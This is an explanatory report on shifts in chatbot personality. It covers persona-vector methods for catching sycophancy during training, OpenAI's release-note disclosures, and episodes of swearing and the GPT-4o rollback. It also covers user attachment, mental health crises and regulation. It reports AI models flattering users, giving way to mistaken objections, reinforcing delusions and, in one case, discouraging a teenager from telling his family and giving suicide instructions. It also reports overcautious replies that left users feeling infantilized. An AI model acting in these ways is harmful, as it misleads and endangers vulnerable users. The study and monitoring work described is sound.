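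1. They give Claude the trait's name and a short description. Claude writes pairs of system prompts, one encouraging the trait and one discouraging it, along with questions likely to bring it out.
2. The model under study answers the questions under both kinds of prompt. A grader model scores the answers, and the researchers keep only those that behaved as their prompt intended.
3. For each layer, they average the model's activity over the words of each answer, and then over all the answers of each kind.
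4. They subtract one average from the other:

 v = mean activity (sycophantic answers) − mean activity (other answers).

This invented example uses vectors of two numbers, though real ones have thousands. If the sycophantic answers average (4, 3) and the others average (1, −1), then v is the difference, (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the direction is (0.6, 0.8). Multiplying a model's average activity by the matching numbers in the direction and adding the results gives the model's position along it. An old model with average activity of (1, 0) scores 0.6, and an updated one at (2, 1) scores 2.0. The update has moved the model by 1.4, which is 28% of the distance between the averages for the two kinds of answer.

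The researchers confirmed that the vector affects behaviour by adding it to the model's activations while the model wrote, which made its answers more sycophantic.

They then fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on a range of datasets, some full of the unwanted traits and others containing mistakes in subjects such as medicine or maths. Models that training had moved further along a trait's vector showed more of that trait, with correlations between 0.76 and 0.97. A company could repeat this measurement on every checkpoint, without users or a finished product, and notice a shift in time to change the training.

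The vectors don't separate traits cleanly. Using the vector for one trait to predict a different one still gave correlations of 0.34 to 0.86. A rise along the sycophancy vector is therefore a reason to look closer, but it doesn't establish that the model has become more sycophantic.

Researchers can also use the same vector to flag training data before training. For each example, they measure how far the answer lies along the vector, then subtract the figure for the answer the model would have written itself, because some questions produce a high figure whatever the answer. A large positive difference means that the example would shift the model towards the trait.

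Training on the highest-scoring examples from a large collection of real chatbot conversations produced more of the trait than training on random ones. This remained true after a grader model removed the examples that openly showed the trait. Some of the examples flagged for sycophancy were requests for romantic role-play, which a person screening for flattery could easily have let through.

Chen and colleagues also tried adding the vector for an unwanted trait during training and removing it afterwards. With the vector added, the model doesn't have to shift in that direction to fit the data. The models picked up less of the trait and mostly kept their general abilities.

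These results come from supervised fine-tuning of models much smaller than ChatGPT's. OpenAI blamed HH on reward signals, but the main experiments did not test whether the vectors would track a shift from reinforcement learning equally well. Someone also has to choose which traits to make vectors for. Nobody would have made one for goblins, though OpenAI's staff could have made one for sycophancy, which they were already discussing before HH.

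### Noticing a problem and acting on it

OpenAI's releases since May 2025 suggest that it has become better at noticing personality changes, but they provide little evidence that it will stop a launch because of one. System cards describe only the models a company chose to release, so if OpenAI has dropped a candidate model for being too flattering, outsiders would probably never hear of it.

The reliance tests showed a warning sign for GPT-5.1 before launch, but OpenAI released it anyway, and users found the model overfamiliar. Overfamiliarity was harder to judge because OpenAI had set out to make the model warmer, and no published test defined the point at which warmth became excessive.

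OpenAI had more warning with GPT-5.5. Nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback, the replays revealed the overeager behaviour, and staff noticed the goblins during testing. OpenAI could then delay the model, retrain it or patch it with an instruction, and it chose the last. That was reasonable for a harmless tic, but it would be a poor fix for flattery, which the system prompt patch of April 2025 had failed to remove completely.

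When a test finds a problem in a finished model, the company will always be left with those expensive choices. It would have cheaper ones if it counted stock phrases after each stage of training or checked persona vectors at each checkpoint.

Even when a company knows about a problem, it may decide that other improvements matter more. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2 in November 2026, Altman wrote that it had "more work ahead of us on making the models nice to work with". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, reported mostly negative feedback on the larger version, Astra, which he found brilliant at hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted. Testing doesn't seem to have missed this weakness, since Altman acknowledged it at launch. OpenAI said it would prioritize the problem in upcoming versions.

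### Is sycophancy falling?

Results depend on which kind of sycophancy researchers measure and how hard they push the model. In the broadest comparison, Queen and Zou repeated the original experiments on 20 models that eight developers released between July 2024 and September 2026, and fitted a trend to each effect. They called a finding expired if at most a fifth of the original effect remained by the end of September 2026.

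Six of the 11 findings about sycophancy and deception no longer held. Models had largely stopped abandoning correct answers when challenged, but their tendency to match praise to the user's own preference had grown stronger, and that is closer to what people disliked about HH. Companies seem to have made the most progress on the errors that tests measure most often.

The first of those results appears to conflict with the high failure rates that Tang and colleagues measured in recent models. The likely explanation is that Tang and colleagues' simulated user kept arguing, while Queen and Zou used the original set-ups, which were probably short. A model may have learned to keep its answer when asked "Are you sure?" but still give in to a user who persists.

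Anthropic's figures from real conversations are much lower. In a passage quoted by Willison, the company reports that Claude was sycophantic in 9% of conversations where people sought personal guidance. Its classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in conversations about spirituality.

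These figures are compatible with the high failure rates in stress tests, which push models much harder than most users do. An overall average can also hide a change in one subject. If relationships made up a tenth of the conversations and the rate there doubled from 25% to 50%, the overall figure would rise only from 9% to 11.5%. A company needs separate scores for each subject to notice such a change.

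Outside researchers have confirmed some of the improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested the models in 20-turn conversations across 14 scenarios, with two research assistants grading each turn. In the ChatGPT interface, GPT-5 was less sycophantic than GPT-4o and reinforced delusions less, though both behaviors remained substantial. OpenAI's own scores changed in the same direction, and OpenAI had not trained GPT-5 on these graders' verdicts.

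The same audit also shows that such a result can quickly go out of date, because one API endpoint's behaviour completely reversed between two tests two months apart. Results from the API also differed from those in the chat interface, so a study that uses only the API may not describe the behaviour that ChatGPT users see.

Businesses that build on these models can run their own tests. Chishti and colleagues propose that each business write down what its product requires, such as a 95% pass rate on certain tasks, and hold back any new model version that falls short. Their trial covered code and formatting, but a business could set similar limits for tone or flattery. They say they chose their thresholds by intuition. They also saw Claude Sonnet 4 pass every test on a database function one day and fail one the next, which they took as a sign of an unannounced change, though it could equally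 have been chance.

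## What users are told, and how a changed personality affects them

Businesses can test a new model before they switch to it, but most ChatGPT users rely on OpenAI to tell them what has changed. After withdrawing HH in 2025, the company promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. It has since announced most of the changes that outsiders can verify, but has rarely listed their limitations.

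### How far OpenAI has kept its promise

OpenAI keeps two public logs. The *ChatGPT release notes* cover the whole product, including new voices and payment methods, and a separate page covers the models. The entries have become more informative about tone. In November 2024, OpenAI announced a new version of GPT-4o mini without describing what had changed. In February 2026, it wrote that GPT-5.2 Instant's replies would be "more measured and grounded in tone".

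Readers can roughly check whether the logs are complete by comparing them with OpenAI's changelog for developers. It gives the dates when the company changed the model behind "chat-latest", a name that refers to whichever model ChatGPT currently uses. Three of those dates fell between June and October 2026, and the ChatGPT notes have an entry about a new or updated model for each. But OpenAI writes all of these pages, so this check would miss any update that the company left out of all of them.

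The notes are patchier about problems.

| Change | When OpenAI announced it | Problems it mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Voice update, June 2025 | On release | Occasional drops in audio quality, and stray sounds resembling adverts or music |
| New o4-mini snapshot, June 2025 | In the model notes, only when withdrawing it less than a week later | Automated monitoring had found more flagged content |
| Shorter thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking, January 2026 | 25 days later | One of the cuts was accidental |
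| GPT-5.5 Instant update, June 2026 | On release | None |
| GPT-5.6 update, August 2026 | On release | None |

The January change affected how long the model worked on a problem before answering. On 10 January, OpenAI reduced the thinking time for two settings because users preferred faster replies, and unintentionally reduced it for a third, called Extended. On 4 February, it restored Extended and disclosed all the cuts. For almost four weeks, people who had asked for longer thinking got less of it with no explanation. They could easily have concluded that the model had become lazy, although OpenAI had changed a setting rather than retrained the model.

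Sometimes the first public sign of a fault is a note about its repair. In March 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reduced teaser-style phrases such as "You'll never believe…" in GPT-5.3 Instant. No earlier entry in the model notes mentions the habit, and the company didn't say when it started. The notes don't mention goblins either; OpenAI described those in a separate article. They also omit the updates of 24 June and 6 August 2026, so someone who followed only that page would have missed both.

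### "More fun to talk to"

On 24 June 2026, OpenAI posted on X that it had made GPT-5.5 Instant "more fun to talk to". Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI is making GPT-5.5 Instant 'more fun' to talk to*, found that description open-ended and turned to the release notes for details. OpenAI wrote there that the model would be better at recognising the goal behind a question and carrying context between messages, and that its formatting would be less templated. Paying users got the update first, and free users were due to get it within a day.

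Users who found ChatGPT livelier that week could find the reason in OpenAI's note, but the note was less useful for judging risk. OpenAI listed as an improvement that the model should adapt when users push back on an answer instead of repeating its original approach. That helps when the user has a valid objection, but giving way to a user who is wrong is one of the main forms of sycophancy. OpenAI included no figures to show that it had made the model respond better to valid objections without also making it give way more often to mistaken ones.

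Six weeks later, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) listed the next model's strengths, which included offering a correction "when simply agreeing wouldn't be useful".

### The swearing of August 2026

Users discovered the next change themselves. Graham Barlow, an editor at TechRadar, was chatting with ChatGPT about an anime series when it used the f-word to describe a character's behaviour. Barlow had written nothing stronger than "God damn". In TechRadar's *ChatGPT has started dropping unexpected f-bombs*, he reports that colleagues had noticed the same thing and he quickly found two Reddit threads about it. Jordan News' *ChatGPT uses profanity more frequently as users notice sudden shift*, which summarises a Business Insider report, mentions a recipe with an expletive in the quantity of sliced green onions.

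Barlow liked the change, and an Australian user told Business Insider that it made conversations feel more natural. People offered three explanations for the change, and some are better than others.

Barlow suspected the Model Spec, which OpenAI had updated that week. Under the Spec, models should avoid swearing by default, but the context of a conversation can override this guideline. The timing counts against this theory, because OpenAI dates the update to 18 August, and Khaberni's *ChatGPT بات أكثر استخدامًا للألفاظ النابية* (2026), a Jordanian news report from the same day, describes two weeks of complaints. OpenAI's summary of the update doesn't mention swearing, and editing a document doesn't retrain a model already in use.

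Other users thought ChatGPT was copying them. One woman joked to a friend that she had broken it with her own swearing. But *ChatGPT начал ругаться матом*, an article by Вильтовский on a Russian technology site, quotes a Reddit user who never swore and got expletives anyway. The model may have been responding to an informal tone, as it seems to have done with Barlow, but that wouldn't explain why it began doing so in August.

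The switch of models is the most likely explanation for the increase in swearing. On 6 August, OpenAI began replacing GPT-5.5 Instant with new versions of GPT-5.6. Plus and Pro subscribers got a version called Sol, while free users and those on the cheaper Go plan got one called Luna. Business Insider found that the swearing increased at roughly the time free users moved to Luna, but nobody has published counts of swear words from before and after the move.

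An outsider making that comparison could also pick the wrong model. According to OpenAI's system card for the update, *GPT-5.6* (2026), Codex and ChatGPT Work kept the July versions of Sol and Luna while ordinary chats moved to the August ones.

OpenAI declined to comment to Business Insider, and its announcement of 6 August didn't mention swearing. The company may have wanted a model that matched people's tone more closely and accepted some swearing as a result, or it may not have known, so the episode is only a possible missed shift. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) quotes the writer of a November report by the evaluation company Vals, who found that models swear when stuck, and "mostly to themselves". That later finding probably doesn't apply here, because a model giving a recipe for green onions is unlikely to be stuck.

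### When a familiar chatbot changes

People mostly found the swearing funny or mildly excessive. Changes to a chatbot that someone relies on for company can be much more painful. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports on a study by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and his colleagues, who examined reactions to two such changes:

- In February 2023, Replika, an app that provides AI companions, abruptly removed erotic role-play. Italy's data protection authority had raised concerns about risks to minors, but the change also affected adults in other countries.
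- In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which users found colder and less flattering. The company had publicised the new model beforehand.

The researchers collected 54,861 posts from Reddit communities devoted to the two products. They classified posts from the 30 days before and after each update by sentiment, main emotion, and mentions of loss or mental health.

| | Replika | ChatGPT |
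|---|---|---|
| Negative posts before the update | 13% | 20% |
| Negative posts after the update | 38% | 33% |
| Posts about losing the chatbot that also mentioned mental health | About 20% | About 15% |

Posts expressing sadness and anger about a loss also became more common. People wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". Some of those who mentioned mental health used words such as "depressed" or "can't cope".

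The study counted words in posts and didn't assess anyone's health. People who post on Reddit about a chatbot are probably more attached to it than most users, as De Freitas acknowledges. The last row covers only posts about loss, so it doesn't mean that 15% of ChatGPT's users were in distress. Some of the extra negative posts were probably about GPT-5 changes unrelated to warmth, such as automatic model selection.

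ChatGPT's users had some warning and reacted less strongly than Replika's. Replika is designed for intimate relationships, which could explain the difference by itself, so the warning may have had no effect.

Both companies made these changes on purpose, so neither is a shift that testing missed. Still, a user whose companion changes overnight is unlikely to care whether the company planned it. Many people could be affected. Boles cites a poll in which 27% of Americans used chatbots for personal matters such as relationship advice, romantic chats or social connection.

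### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

Less than a week after GPT-5 launched, OpenAI responded to complaints about it. On 13 August 2025, Altman confirmed that GPT-4o was returning for all paying users, according to LatestLY's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-5 Update With New Modes* (2025). He added that the company was working on GPT-5's personality. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by mid-October he was saying OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and that ChatGPT could be friendlier again. OpenAI released GPT-5.1, which was deliberately warmer, in November.

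GPT-4o stayed available to paying users until 13 February 2026. OpenAI announced the retirement date only 15 days in advance, but kept the model in the API.

The company faced a dilemma, because it had good reasons to move people to GPT-5. Common Sense Media, a non-profit, and psychiatrists at Stanford compared the two models in October 2025. They found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems and tailoring advice to particular conditions, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT lab found it much better in simulated mental health crises but still weak at responding to people who felt addicted to chatbots.

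Removing GPT-4o caused grief, but keeping it would have left people with a model that handled crises less well. OpenAI brought it back only for paying users, who probably included many of those most attached to it. That was kind to people who were grieving, but some of them may also have been among those most at risk from a flattering model.

De Freitas doesn't consider attachment to an AI harmful in itself, since it can give people a sense of security, but he thinks it makes them dangerously vulnerable to whatever the company does next. This suggests that when users are attached to a model, the company should warn them of changes and make them gradually, even when the changes are improvements.

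A company might also be able to remove the flattery and keep the warmth, since Cheng and colleagues traced the harm to agreement, not tone. But training a model to be warmer can itself make it agree with users more, so the company would need to measure warmth and agreement separately.

A correction can also go too far. By early 2026, users were complaining that ChatGPT treated them as if they were panicking when they only wanted information. Entrepreneur (2026) reports that some felt "infantilized" and cancelled their subscriptions. OpenAI replied in March that GPT-5.3 Instant "reduces the cringe".

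OpenAI hasn't explained where that tone came from. One possible source is an October 2025 update that trained GPT-5 Instant to detect signs of distress more accurately. Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when the problem is rare. Suppose that 70 in 100,000 users are in a crisis, and that a model detects 90% of them but also wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would respond soothingly to about 1,060 people, of whom only 63 are in a crisis.

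### Deaths and mental health crises

Reporters have documented much more serious harm than annoyance or grief. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine went to hospital and three died. The chatbot told one man that he lived in a computer simulation, and it advised another to warn national security agencies about a mathematical formula he had supposedly invented.

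The conversations are good evidence of what ChatGPT told these people, but not of how often such things happen or what would have happened with a different model. With 800 million people using ChatGPT each week, some would have had a crisis during a conversation regardless of ChatGPT's personality.

Adam Raine, a teenager in California, began talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March 2025 and died by suicide on 11 April. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that ChatGPT periodically suggested a crisis line, but also discouraged him from telling his family and finally gave him instructions. His parents sued OpenAI in August, alleging that ChatGPT's defective design and OpenAI's failure to warn users contributed to his death. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death.

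By late November 2025, three months after the Raines sued, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. No court had yet ruled on whether ChatGPT had caused any of the deaths.

HH can't have contributed to Raine's death, because OpenAI released it almost two weeks after he died. OpenAI also withdrew it after about five days, while the crises in the Times investigation continued through the spring and summer. If a sycophantic personality contributed to those crises, the versions that OpenAI kept in service deserve more attention than HH.

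Personality may not be the only cause. After the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations, which could make even a model that isn't especially flattering dangerous.

Studies have shown cause and effect only for milder outcomes, such as how certain people are that they were right after one sycophantic conversation. Before HH, OpenAI and MIT came closest to studying lasting harm. They surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and recruited 981 people to use it daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but this may be because people who are already lonely or unwell use chatbots more.

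The number of people at risk is uncertain. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of users showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million people. It described users in fragile states as a very small percentage, but mental health professionals told the Times that this may understate the risk, because some studies suggest that 5 to 15% of the population is prone to delusional thinking.

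### What regulators have asked for

In July 2025, four former chief technologists of US government agencies published questions about HH that OpenAI had not answered. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) asks who approved the release, what score a model needed to pass, and how OpenAI had tested its repairs. It also asks how the company told users that they had been talking to a model that validated doubts and fuelled anger. OpenAI had explained this on its website, but someone who acted on HH's advice and didn't read the explanation might never have found out.

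In December 2025, attorneys general from dozens of US states and territories sent a letter to OpenAI and other AI companies. They asked the companies to test models for sycophantic and delusional answers before release, and to let outside auditors examine the models and publish the results. They also asked the companies to directly notify people who had been exposed to harmful sycophantic or delusional answers, much as companies do after a data breach. The letter isn't binding, but attorneys general can sue under their states' existing laws.

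Those laws can cover an update as well as a new product. US consumer protection law generally bans unfair or deceptive practices at any point in a product's life. To challenge a vague release note as deceptive, a regulator would have to show that it was likely to mislead users about something that mattered to them. That might have been possible with HH, whose note mentioned only "subtle changes", but it would be much harder with swearing.

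General bans of this kind don't specify which personality tests a company must run. California's 2025 law on companion chatbots, SB 243, is more specific. It requires operators to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to make clear that the chatbot isn't human if people might think it is, but it doesn't require them to announce a change of personality.

Regulators also need to consider how a company will carry out their demands. The Italian authority was trying to protect minors, but Replika's sudden removal of erotic role-play distressed adults elsewhere. The authority later fined Replika's owner €5 million. When the danger isn't immediate, a regulator could ask for a transition period along with the change.

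### What could protect users

Telling users about a shift is the easiest remedy. OpenAI can't announce a shift it has missed, but it can add a dated correction once it finds one, as it did with thinking time. When OpenAI retires a model, existing conversations automatically continue with a newer one, so someone may return to an old chat and find that the replies sound different. A one-line notice in the chat could explain why. However, people who know about an update may think they see changes that aren't there, which would make their complaints less useful as evidence.

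Fixed snapshots give developers more control, because they can keep using one while they test its successor. This is valuable for a company that runs, say, a support service for vulnerable people. But a snapshot also preserves the model's faults. If ordinary users could have locked their version of ChatGPT in April 2025, some would have stayed on HH after the rollback.

OpenAI generally keeps a ChatGPT model available for 90 days after releasing its successor. When GPT-5.5 Instant replaced GPT-5.3 Instant in May 2026, for example, paying users could keep using the older model for three months. Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026) observed at the time that even subtle changes to a chatbot's tone can trigger a backlash.

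This kind of overlap gives people time to adjust and lets them check whether the model has really changed. However, the company has to keep running the old model, and free users usually don't get access to it. For most changes of tone, an overlap and a clear notice still seem worthwhile. When the old model is dangerous, the company should shorten the overlap and offer people other support.

Selectable personalities let people adjust the new model instead of keeping the old one. By the end of 2025, ChatGPT had eight presets, including Friendly, Candid and Cynical. It also had controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists. These settings can make a model sound more like its predecessor, but they can't restore what training has changed. They can also cause problems, as when OpenAI's reward for the Nerdy preset helped spread references to goblins.

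Each option also adds to the testing. If each of the four controls can be raised, lowered or left alone, there are 81 combinations, or 648 with the eight presets. Testing them all before every update would be impractical, so a company would have to test a sample. It could sensibly start with the warmest and most enthusiastic settings, because people who miss a flattering model are likely to choose them.
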